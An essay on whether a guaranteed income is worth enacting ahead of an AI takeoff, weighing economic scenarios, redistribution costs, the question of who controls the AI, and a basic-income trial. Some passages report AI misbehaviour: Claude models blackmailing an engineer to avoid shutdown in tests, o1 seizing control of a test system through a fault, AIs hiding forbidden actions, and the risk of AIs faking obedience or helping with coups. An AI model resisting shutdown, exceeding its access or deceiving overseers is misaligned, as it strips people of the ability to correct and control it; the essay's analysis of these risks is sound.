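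Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reaches a similar conclusion in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*. He sees "a solid chance" that AI able to replace scientists and engineers will arrive, and bring an explosion in productivity, before AI leaves anyone without a useful skill. He points out that if AI replaced America's three million truck drivers, they would look for other work. To make people permanently unemployable, AI would have to outperform them at essentially everything, including caring for the old, intricate manual work, and interviewing neighbours. AI might not need those skills to replace scientists and engineers.

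This is a good argument about permanent unemployment, but the household in the example can't survive six months of temporary unemployment. Karnofsky sets temporary unemployment aside as a normal part of economic life. In his reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Tyler Cowen gives an example of how long "temporary" can be. The machines of the Industrial Revolution began to spread in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers did not see big wage gains until the 1840s. One of Cowen's readers objected that steam power did not reach most industries until the 1830s, so machines may not be the only cause of the delay.

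If AI can do science before it can look after the old or fix a pipe, as Karnofsky describes, people will still have jobs on the day of the takeoff, but many office workers could lose theirs soon afterwards, when few robots have been built. People would then not need a guaranteed income as a bridge before the takeoff, but may need one after it.

### How fast is AI improving?

Yudkowsky's argument relies on AI speeding up its own development faster than the rest of the economy adopts it, and there is now some evidence on both. In July 2026 METR, a group that measures what AI can do, published a short paper by Thomas Kwa in its *Notes* on work at Anthropic, whose staff were adding eight times as much code a day to their projects as before AI. Kwa argues that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive. Adoption elsewhere is slow, with only 18 percent of American firms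 using AI in late 2025, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). This is the pattern Yudkowsky predicted, although people still do much of the work of developing AI.

A more direct measure of progress is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since 2022, which the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before its developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

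This doesn't show that AI is getting smarter seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training, which this measure misses. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user gw gives a more mundane explanation, which seems quite plausible as a starting assumption. It is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then put the delayed research from that period into one model around March 2026. If so, the recent slope mostly reflects catching up and will not last.

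Broader tests show a less dramatic change. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that two indices of what models can do show no break like the one in the loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of its four measures, but that acceleration dates from the arrival of models that reason step by step. The fourth measure, in which models got only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed none. AI is improving fast and progress has probably sped up, but these trends run over months and years, so we can't tell from them whether a jump lasting days will follow.

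The speed is also partly a choice. Pachocki wants developers to agree on loss thresholds, and to cross each one only when they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training. Both want to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Such thresholds might be well worth having, but the slower, safer takeoff could also keep AI for years at a level where it can do many people's jobs but can't yet make everyone rich. People would then need a guaranteed income for longer.

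### Who has lost work so far?

The best evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for other changes at their firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. Their summary of the paper's August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that there was still no broad loss of jobs across the economy, but that the gap for young people had grown to 19 percent.

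The 19 percent figure compares young people in exposed jobs with their peers in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that AI has put a fifth of young people out of work. Huxiu's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026), a Chinese account of the revision, puts the figure at 15 percent for July 2025 and attributes most of the gap to firms hiring fewer beginners. It also reports the researchers' warnings that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

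Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in American unemployment figures for June to August 2026 and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. The two results are compatible because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and works in a café instead adds to the gap in the payroll data without being unemployed.

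As Yudkowsky and Karnofsky expected, mass unemployment has not come first. But the early job losses, if AI is the cause, have fallen on people existing support serves badly. American unemployment insurance generally requires a recent work record, so someone who has never had a job can't claim it. Moravec's proposal to keep lowering the pension age would also reach a 23-year-old last.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

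The most detailed recent estimates for a slow takeoff come from a paper that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic. They divide the economy into tasks and ask how many of them AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much more productive it makes each task, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. They sort workers into "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and all the others, from construction to nursing care. They use this model to project what happens by 2030 under three sets of assumptions, but don't estimate how likely each set is.

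| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
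| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15.4 percent a year. Total labour income hardly changes, because the economy is a third larger but workers' share of it is a quarter smaller. Owners of capital receive the whole gain, which raises their income by 81 percent.

The total does not show how much earnings shift among workers. As a group, cognitive workers earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI, and workers in other occupations gain almost exactly what cognitive workers lose. Nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, and moving to other occupations is hard. In past data, only 19 percent of people who left unemployment after a cognitive job took a job outside the cognitive occupations. In the researchers' survey of 10,980 American adults, the typical respondent expected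 a worker displaced by AI in 2030 to need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with three in normal times. The household with three months' savings would be $20,000 short.

Wages also depend on how fast machines and buildings can be built. In the main results, their supply grows by 3 percent when the return on them rises by 1 percent. If it grows by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme case is 9.2 percent below its level without AI, instead of 9.7 percent above. When machines are scarcer, their owners can charge more, which leaves less for wages.

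Moderately productive AI could be harder on workers than highly productive AI. In one variant, AI is only moderately productive but replaces people to the same degree as in the extreme case, new machines are slow to arrive, and displaced workers struggle to find jobs. Output rises by 7.2 percent, but 84 percent of that gain is needed to keep cognitive workers as well off as they would have been without AI.

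The model does not forecast superintelligence. It stops in 2030, and workers outside the office do so well in it because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably driven by AI that improves itself, but the model omits some of the feedback between automation and research, so it cannot produce an explosion.

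### How much would a government have to redistribute?

The economist Alex Tabarrok draws an optimistic conclusion from figures like these. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, starts from the fact that labour income is the labour share multiplied by total output. If Y₀ is what output would have been without AI, Y is actual output, and s is the labour share, then the transfer needed to make workers as a group whole, as a fraction of output, is

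T = 0.60 × (Y₀/Y) − s

If the result is negative, workers need no transfer. Suppose that output per person would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI and grows by 10 percent with it. After ten years, the labour share can fall from 60 percent to 28 percent before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. In the most dramatic of Tabarrok's examples, it falls to 22.9 percent, and a transfer of 5.3 percent of output makes up the difference.

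Fully compensating each group of workers for its losses costs more. Korinek and colleagues estimate that compensating cognitive workers in their extreme case would cost about 9 percent of output, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. They say no government has done this on such a scale in response to new technology. Tabarrok replies in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) that the task is smaller than it looks. As accountants retire, young people can train as nurses instead of replacing them. Governments can also shift taxes from wages to spending, so that owners of capital help to pay. Governments have also paid out large sums before, including unemployment benefits of about 2.5 percent of output in 2020 and Britain's payment of about 5 percent to slaveowners after abolition.

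The first reply needs time, and Tabarrok concedes that it won't help much by 2030. The slaveowners are a poor precedent because they were rich and well represented in Parliament, and people who have lost their wages may be neither. The benefits of 2020, which Congress approved within weeks of the first shutdowns, are a better precedent. They suggest that a government can act quickly when everyone sees the emergency and the tax system still works.

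The last three rows below apply Tabarrok's formula to a case he did not have in mind, a world in which wages have disappeared.

| Case | Output, compared with no AI | Labour share | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's extreme case in 2030 | 1.3 times | 45.2% | About zero |
| Tabarrok's most dramatic example, after ten years | 2.1 times | 22.9% | 5.3% of output |
| No wages, after ten years of 10 percent growth | 2.1 times | 0 | 28% of output |
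| No wages, after hundredfold growth | 100 times | 0 | 0.6% of output |
| No wages, before output has grown | The same | 0 | 60% of output |

The last row shows the extreme case of a fast takeoff with slow building. Supporting everybody would take 60 percent of a country's output in the months before the robots multiplied, but only 0.6 percent afterward. People would need the money before growth had made redistribution cheap.

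A guaranteed income would not have to replace everyone's whole wage. Hoynes and Rothstein estimated that giving every American adult $12,000 a year would cost $3 trillion. That was about 15 percent of output in 2017, and a quarter of what replacing all wages would take. It is affordable in principle even on the first day of the transition. But rich countries raise most of their revenue from earnings, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that this tax base may erode when the need for redistribution is greatest. A government that waited for wages to collapse before funding a guaranteed income would also have to find a new way to tax.

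## What would the AI in control have to want?

Estimates of how much a government would have to redistribute assume that it can tax whoever owns the machines, but after a takeoff it may not be able to. If one AI controls the world's resources, people will get whatever that AI wants them to have, or whatever its owner tells it to give them. The AI might care about everyone equally, obey an owner or a government, or have goals unrelated to human welfare. There might also be many powerful AIs, with none in control. A guaranteed income would be pointless in some of these cases and badly needed in others.

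### Does power corrupt machines?

In May 2001, Yudkowsky predicted that the world's last few hunter-gatherer tribes would join "the transhuman club the same day I do". For that to happen, an AI would need almost unlimited power and no wish to favour anyone. People with far less power have a poor record of impartiality.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky attributed the human tendency to abuse power to evolution, which presumably favoured ancestors who seized power and used it to raise more children. An AI has no such ancestors, so he thought the human record did not show that power would corrupt it. He therefore saw no good reason for a benevolent AI not to race to superintelligence and gain as much control over the material world as it could. He said this conclusion was "strictly contingent" on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power.

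Alex Bokov objected in October 2001 that governments and giant corporations are already superhuman, and not friendly. Yudkowsky replied that they are just human individuals, no more intelligent than a person: "A corporation of Neanderthals cannot outsmart a human." That answers Bokov's examples, but a corporation that isn't superintelligent could still own a superintelligence.

A bigger problem is that an AI could seize power without being corrupted. A corrupt ruler starts out wanting good things and comes to want power for its own sake, but an AI might want power only because it helps with almost any goal. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2024 about the chess program Stockfish, which has nothing like human passion but still fights for every pawn because that is how it wins.

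In 2001 he was also picturing an AI designed from scratch. Today's developers train AI on huge amounts of human writing, including many stories about machines that turn on their makers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace some bad behaviour to this training data. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think that safety training had left gaps, and that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In one scenario it behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. So an AI can pick up bad ideas about power from human writing even though it didn't evolve as we did.

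Yudkowsky had once been even more confident. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, recalls that at sixteen he thought he only had to create a powerful self-improving AI and it would turn out friendly. He did not admit the problem until he was twenty. In December 2004 he wrote on another mailing list that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", meaning superintelligences. By the time of the 2001 debate he already believed that somebody had to build the benevolence in. He later changed his view of how hard that is, and by 2024 he was saying that AI companies cannot do it with machine learning.

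### What would humanity want?

Even an incorruptible AI needs a goal. In December 2001, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute wrote that a Sysop, the AI that would run the Solar System, was about creating "the most perfect universe possible". Jeff Bone replied that nobody had properly defined this, and that perhaps nobody could in a way everyone would accept, since safety always requires giving up some liberty. Atkins had also said that the AI would choose for itself what to become, and that if it stayed Friendly it would not choose anything that was "not worth the risks". Bone rightly called this tautological, and it also leaves open what anyone would receive.

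In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful AI would see that Fred wants the diamond. Or suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that this will protect other people, when he just hates Steve. The AI would leave that wish out, because Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded.

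The AI would give less weight to a wish that contradicts the person's other wishes, that it can't predict reliably, or that the person would struggle to understand even if someone explained it. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The programmers would have no more say than anyone else. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. You would not tell the programmers to listen to people like Dennis if you had to advise them without mentioning your own name.

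The 2004 plan keeps the equal concern of 2001 but drops the promise of equal shares. The AI would have to work out the rule of division from what people would want, and Yudkowsky mentioned that humanity might abandon private property. He also decided against an AI that grants each person their own wishes from the start, because its programmers would have to settle forever who counts as an individual and how one person's wishes limit another's. He argued that humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back. Equal shares with permanent property rights look like another rule that humanity might choose but programmers should not build in.

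What would such an AI do about income? Yudkowsky suggested that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. An equal division of the Solar System is very specific, and people who own a great deal might oppose it strongly and clearly. Letting nobody starve only rules out a bad outcome, and hardly anyone would object. Under these rules the AI is therefore more likely to put a floor under everyone's living standard than to give everyone the same. That would be close to a guaranteed income, with the AI as guarantor. (Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules within two days of writing them, so they are only a rough guide.)

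The AI might also do nothing. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut itself down safely. Everyone would then still be alive and need an income.

The 2004 plan also partly answers the complaint that people could neither vote a Sysop out nor take it to court. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were against having an AI act on them, the AI would replace itself or shut down. But this would depend on the extrapolated wishes, not the ones people have now. If a man protested that he was getting too little, the AI might tell him that a wiser version of himself was satisfied. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who said this, but he thought it safer coming from an AI, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of meddling in other people's lives. His argument therefore depends again on the claim that machines lack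 our faults.

### How much would a benevolent ruler have to know?

Anders Sandberg had raised a different objection on the Extropians list in August 2001. An enlightened despot needs accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can have. An AI would have the same problem, because it would have to process about as much information as the whole of society does. That would make it a large part of society, and a source of still more information to analyse. Whenever anything else became more complex, the AI would have to grow to keep ahead. Either it would have to limit growth, or society would end up spending most of its resources on monitoring itself.

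Brian Atkins replied that a Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex being under its care, though with more capacity. Once it had worked out how to handle one kind of thing, it could store the "recipe" and reuse it. It could also place copies of itself around the Solar System. He expected the cost to be fairly stable, like what we pay for electricity or government today.

Neither of them gave numbers, but a simple formula shows what they disagreed about. If monitoring a person takes m times as much computing as that person uses, the AI needs

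m / (1 + m)

of all the computing there is. If m is 0.01, as Brian Atkins's recipes might allow, the AI uses about 1 percent, however many people there are. If m is 1, it uses half. Sandberg's worst case requires m to be above 1, or to rise as society grows. It could rise if the AI had to follow dealings between people as well as the people themselves, since six billion people form about 18 billion billion pairs. Most pairs never meet, though, so Brian Atkins probably has the better of this as far as preventing violence goes.

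Sandberg's point applies more strongly to an AI that tries to give people what they want. It would need to know who prefers a garden and who prefers a piano, and to keep up as they changed their minds. An AI without this knowledge could give everyone an equal amount of money, or of something else they can trade, and let them choose, which is a universal basic income. So if Sandberg is right, a benevolent AI has a good reason to pay people an income, and it would only have to decide how much.

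### An army that never refuses

As Scott Alexander suggested, a company is more likely to build an AI that obeys it than one that answers to all humanity. Such an AI is aligned with its makers, though people often just call it "aligned". Whether anyone else benefits depends on what the makers want, and other people have less power to change the outcome when the AI obeys its makers more reliably.

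Even dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who sometimes refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and describes three ways such AI could help a small group or even one person do so.

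Leaders could replace their staff with AIs that are loyal only to them, so nobody in the chain of command would refuse an order. Someone could build secret loyalties into AIs that other people rely on, including the armed forces. Or a few officials in a company or government could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to gain power until they could take over. Davidson and colleagues think that the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a takeover could happen even in an established democracy.

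A hard takeoff would make exclusive access almost automatic. If a company's AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, its leaders could have the world's only superintelligence before any parliament had debated it. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies including rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, sharing the strongest systems among several parties, and having governments buy AI from more than one supplier. These take months or years to set up, so they would have to be in place before the takeoff began. A slow takeoff would allow more time for them, though power might also concentrate gradually as a few people grew much richer than everyone else.

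If a government controls the AI and still obeys its own laws, a guaranteed income would be very useful. It would define what the government owed to people whose work it no longer needed, and those people could cite it in court or at an election. The AI would make the income easy to fund.

If the AI obeys someone who can ignore the law, the guarantee is worth only what that person chooses to pay. Supporting everyone might cost a tiny fraction of the new wealth, so even a mildly generous ruler might do it. But people couldn't force the ruler to pay. Rulers today have to keep enough of the population content to keep the army, the tax office and the power stations running, but a ruler with an obedient superintelligence wouldn't need people's cooperation.

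Seizing power this way would be risky for the plotters too. They would have to trust the AI with everything and would have few people left to check on it, so an AI that only seemed obedient could easily take power for itself.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no interest in us would not spare the Earth, although some optimists think the Solar System is so large that it would hardly need our planet. A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible would surround the Sun with collectors. Leaving a gap so that daylight still reached the Earth would reduce the energy it collected by 0.0000000454 percent. Yudkowsky compares this to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion and will not send you $77.18, the same fraction of his wealth, just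 because he can afford it.

Arnault could give the money if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky's point is that his willingness matters far more than the size of his fortune. Keeping people alive would not even require all of the Earth's sunlight. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 billion watts, which is about a thirtieth of a cent if the Sun's whole output is scaled to Arnault's fortune. An AI would readily give up that little power if it cared about us, but would otherwise have no reason to.

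Yudkowsky gives two reasons why an AI would want the whole Sun. The first is that companies train AI to persist. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 found another fault that gave it control of the system running the test, started the program itself and had it print the answer. The second is that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. The o1 test is weak evidence, because persisting at a set task is quite different from wanting all the energy in the Solar System. The second argument is better, because it explains why companies would keep building AIs even after making a contented one.

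One reply is that very slight concern would be enough. The AI would leave the gap for Earth's sunlight if keeping the Earth alive mattered to it more than 0.0000000454 percent as much as everything else it could do with the Sun. Perhaps it would keep us as a museum piece. Yudkowsky accepts that fondness for something on Earth would change the result, but doubts that the AI would happen to be fond of us. If Arnault gave $77 to each of many things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

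The odds look better than this for an AI trained on human writing, which is full of concern for people, because its goals would not be a random draw. Still, an AI with slight concern for people might satisfy it in ways we would hate, such as keeping only a thousand people in comfort or storing a record of everyone's brain. The AI would also give up the most by sparing the Earth at the beginning, when its only mines, factories and power stations would be here.

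Another reply is that comparative advantage would let us trade with the AI and pay for our sunlight. Yudkowsky tests this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia makes 10 hot dogs in 6 hours or 15 buns in 4, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours respectively, so both gain.

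This works only if Freedonia can't take over Sylvania's kitchens. Freedonians could make the same 45 hot dogs there in 27 hours. If they could take the kitchens and supply enough workers, they would gain more by doing so than by trading. An AI that can copy itself has all the workers it needs, but it lacks land and energy. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still do useful work after cars arrived, but not always enough to pay for their hay.

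Trade might protect people for a while in a slow takeoff, when the AI still needed power stations and chip factories that humans ran. After a hard takeoff, that protection could last only until the AI had built its own.

An AI that took everything would make a guaranteed income worthless, since nobody would be alive to receive it. If it took the rest of the Solar System but left the Earth alone, people would still have jobs, rents and governments much like today's, and a guaranteed income would be about as useful as it is now.

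### Would trained values survive a takeoff?

The likelihood of each case depends partly on whether developers can give an AI values it will keep acting on in new situations. Research from 2026 gives mixed results.

Kutasov and colleagues tested several kinds of training using scenarios in which an AI could get what it wanted through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They first trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3 percent. But training on cases so close to the test did little to improve the model's behaviour in separate, broader audits.

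Examples of Claude advising a person who faced an ethical dilemma worked much better. They cut misbehaviour almost to zero with less than a twentieth as much text as the largest set of test-like examples, and improved the audit results too. The AI faced no temptation itself in these examples, so it had apparently learned something more general than how to pass the test. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

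In another laboratory study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first read different descriptions of how they should behave. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear once the model learned to reason through problems. In realistic tests, it also made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.

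Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Such behaviour may also be getting harder to spot, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

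Some alignment researchers are fairly happy with current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) writes that choosing between the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human would be close, but that Claude's would probably be the pick. However, evhub is very worried about future models. Kutasov and colleagues also say that nobody has yet solved how to align a superintelligence.

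An AI could pass every test for blackmail and sabotage and still give its owner everything, so passing wouldn't show that a guaranteed income was unnecessary. The tests also can't show how an AI would behave once nobody could stop it, because nobody can safely create that situation. In a hard takeoff, an AI would go from situations its makers had tested to being unstoppable within days.

In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a simple brake on self-improvement. An AI that normally made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, and suddenly made 50,000, would stop improving itself and call its programmers. He thought every self-improving system should have a brake like this, but only as a stopgap. A clever enough AI would notice the brake and keep it only if it agreed with the reasons for having one. If the brake worked, it would slow a hard takeoff and give people more time to check the AI's values. They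 might also need a guaranteed income for longer.

### Many AIs and no ruler

Sandberg preferred a future with no ruler, in which society keeps growing and changing and people develop ways to deal with the disasters that happen. Brian Atkins called this gambling. He thought a single disaster could kill everyone if six billion people were far more powerful than people are today. Sandberg doubted that any technology is so instantly devastating that only a ruler could contain it.

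For someone with no income, much depends on whether the AIs and their owners keep agreements. Suppose there are ten superintelligences, each with an independent 10 percent chance of caring slightly about people. The chance that at least one cares is 65 percent, and one may be enough if they respect one another's property. An AI that owned a tenth of the Sun's output could buy the Earth's sunlight from the other nine for less than a hundred-millionth of its income.

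The same arithmetic applies to aggressors, which were Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a single Sysop. If each of the ten AIs has a 10 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one is an aggressor is also 65 percent, and a single unrestrained aggressor may be enough to ruin everyone. So having more AIs helps people if something enforces property rights, and otherwise harms them. But several AIs that each had something to lose might also join forces against an aggressor, much as countries do.

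If the AIs belong to many owners and the law still works, the result is the unequal market economy in which people without property earn no wages but still have to pay for goods. A guaranteed income would matter most here, because no controlling AI would hand out shares. The government could tax the many owners, but it would probably need AI about as capable as theirs to collect. This case is also the closest to late 2026, when several companies have AIs of similar ability.

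The table assumes that a guaranteed income is already law when the takeoff begins. The income is redundant if people would be provided for anyway, useful if it would reach people who would otherwise go without, and worthless if nobody could enforce payment or nobody was left to receive it.

| Who controls the AI, and what it wants | Hard takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One AI that serves everyone equally | **Redundant.** The AI can share out existing food and housing at once while it builds more. | **Useful, then redundant.** People need an income during the years before the AI can provide for them. |
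| One AI that obeys an owner or a government | **Useful** if a government that keeps its laws is in charge. **Worthless** if the owner can ignore the law. | **Useful** while courts and elections can still hold the owner to the law. **Worthless** if power becomes concentrated enough to escape them. |
| One AI with goals unrelated to human welfare | **Worthless.** People are dead or have no claim on anything. If the AI spares the Earth, the guarantee is about as useful as it is today. | **Useful, then worthless.** It supports people only until the AI no longer needs them or their property. |
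| Many AIs, none in control | **Useful** if the AIs and their owners obey the law. **Worthless** if an aggressor wins before anyone can stop it. | **Useful.** Wages disappear, goods still have prices, and the government has time to learn how to tax the owners. |

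## Is it worth enacting a guarantee beforehand, and would it last?

A government deciding on a guaranteed income today can't know which kind of takeoff is coming, if any, so it can't know whether the guarantee would turn out to be redundant, useful or worthless. The guarantee may still be worth enacting, just as house insurance may be worth its price even though the house will probably never burn down and the insurer might be bankrupt if it does.

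### When is the insurance worth buying?

Let q be the chance of a transition in which a guarantee would help, and s the chance that the government still honours it when that transition comes. Let B be the benefit of having it then, and C the cost of keeping it in force until then. Enacting it beforehand is worthwhile if

q × s × B > C

If q is 0.5 and s is 0.4, then q × s is 0.2, so the benefit has to be more than five times the cost. The table gives the break-even ratio for other guesses at q and s.

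| | s = 0.8 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 2.5 times | 5 times | 20 times |
| q = 0.1 | 12.5 times | 25 times | 100 times |

Someone who is nearly certain of a hard takeoff that ends well has a low q, and so does someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone, because a guarantee helps in neither case. But even at a q of 0.1, a guarantee could still be worth enacting as insurance if it is cheap. Rejecting it because a hard takeoff is likely therefore requires a view about what it costs.

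C is much smaller than the $3 trillion a year that Hoynes and Rothstein estimated for the United States, because most of that sum would move from some people to others, who could still spend it. The country as a whole would lose only the expense of running the scheme, the work that recipients stop doing, and the work that taxpayers stop doing because they keep less of what they earn.

### Would people stop working?

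In 2001 Yudkowsky feared that a guaranteed income would cut production before society could absorb the loss. Corbin had a similar fear and guessed that about a third of the workforce might quit within five years. Atkins thought this much too pessimistic. By her figures, only a quarter of major lottery winners give up work, and they have far more money than a guaranteed income would provide. Broderick, who wanted the guarantee, replied that most people more or less hate their jobs and that industrial work is soul-destroying, which, if true, makes Corbin's guess more plausible.

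The best American evidence since then comes from a trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The researchers chose 1,000 people at random from 3,000 low-income volunteers aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, and two charities gave each of them $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 got $50 a month as a comparison group. Participants' households earned $29,900 a year on average, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by 40 percent. Just over half of the participants had a job, according to the US government's Pathways to Work database.

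Excluding the payments, the recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. Their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower, and they worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut back by about as much, so households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar they received.

Participants used a phone app to keep diaries of how they spent their days. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job-hunting or self-improvement. Broderick had hoped in 1998 that people would use a guarantee to retrain or start a small business. Recipients became more interested in starting businesses, but they were not significantly more likely to start one or to earn a degree, and they did not find better jobs.

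This is a real loss, but it is far less than a third of the workforce. It also overstates what the recipients lost, since they presumably valued the free time more than the wages they gave up.

The trial can't settle the matter, though. People who know that the money will stop after three years have a reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent guarantee might reduce work more. (The effect on earnings did grow as the trial went on.) But some people may have taken time off because the chance would not last. A thousand recipients across 19 counties are also too few to make employers raise wages for unpleasant jobs, or to change what neighbours think of someone who doesn't work. Nobody in the trial paid higher taxes to fund it, so it can't measure how taxpayers would respond.

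The trial also did not take place during a takeoff, when losing an hour of human work would matter little because a machine could do it for almost nothing. Yudkowsky's fear therefore applies to the years before machines take over the work, when the country would be paying for the guarantee as insurance.

Recipients saved little of what they received, since they spent nearly all of it or used it to work less. This matters more for the insurance argument than for ordinary welfare policy, because ten years of payments before a takeoff would leave most people without much of a reserve. An early guarantee would therefore protect them only if the payments continued after the takeoff.

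### A rough sum

Suppose the whole country responds as the trial's recipients did, and the guarantee is in force for ten years before people need it. Each recipient produces $1,800 a year less, so C is $18,000, ignoring the effect of the taxes.

For B, suppose that a person then loses all wages for 18 months and would otherwise have $4,000 a year from relatives. The guarantee adds $12,000 a year. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, raising this person from $4,000 to $16,000 is worth as much as giving people who earn $60,000 an extra

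$60,000 × ln(16,000/4,000) ≈ $83,000

between them. Over 18 months that comes to about $125,000. If taxpayers who earn $60,000 put up the $18,000, the net benefit is about $107,000.

B is then about six times C, just enough to justify the guarantee if q is 0.5 and s is 0.4. If the government enacted it only two years before people needed it, C would be $3,600 and B about 30 times C. Even someone with a q of 0.1 should then want it, but nobody knows when those two years will begin.

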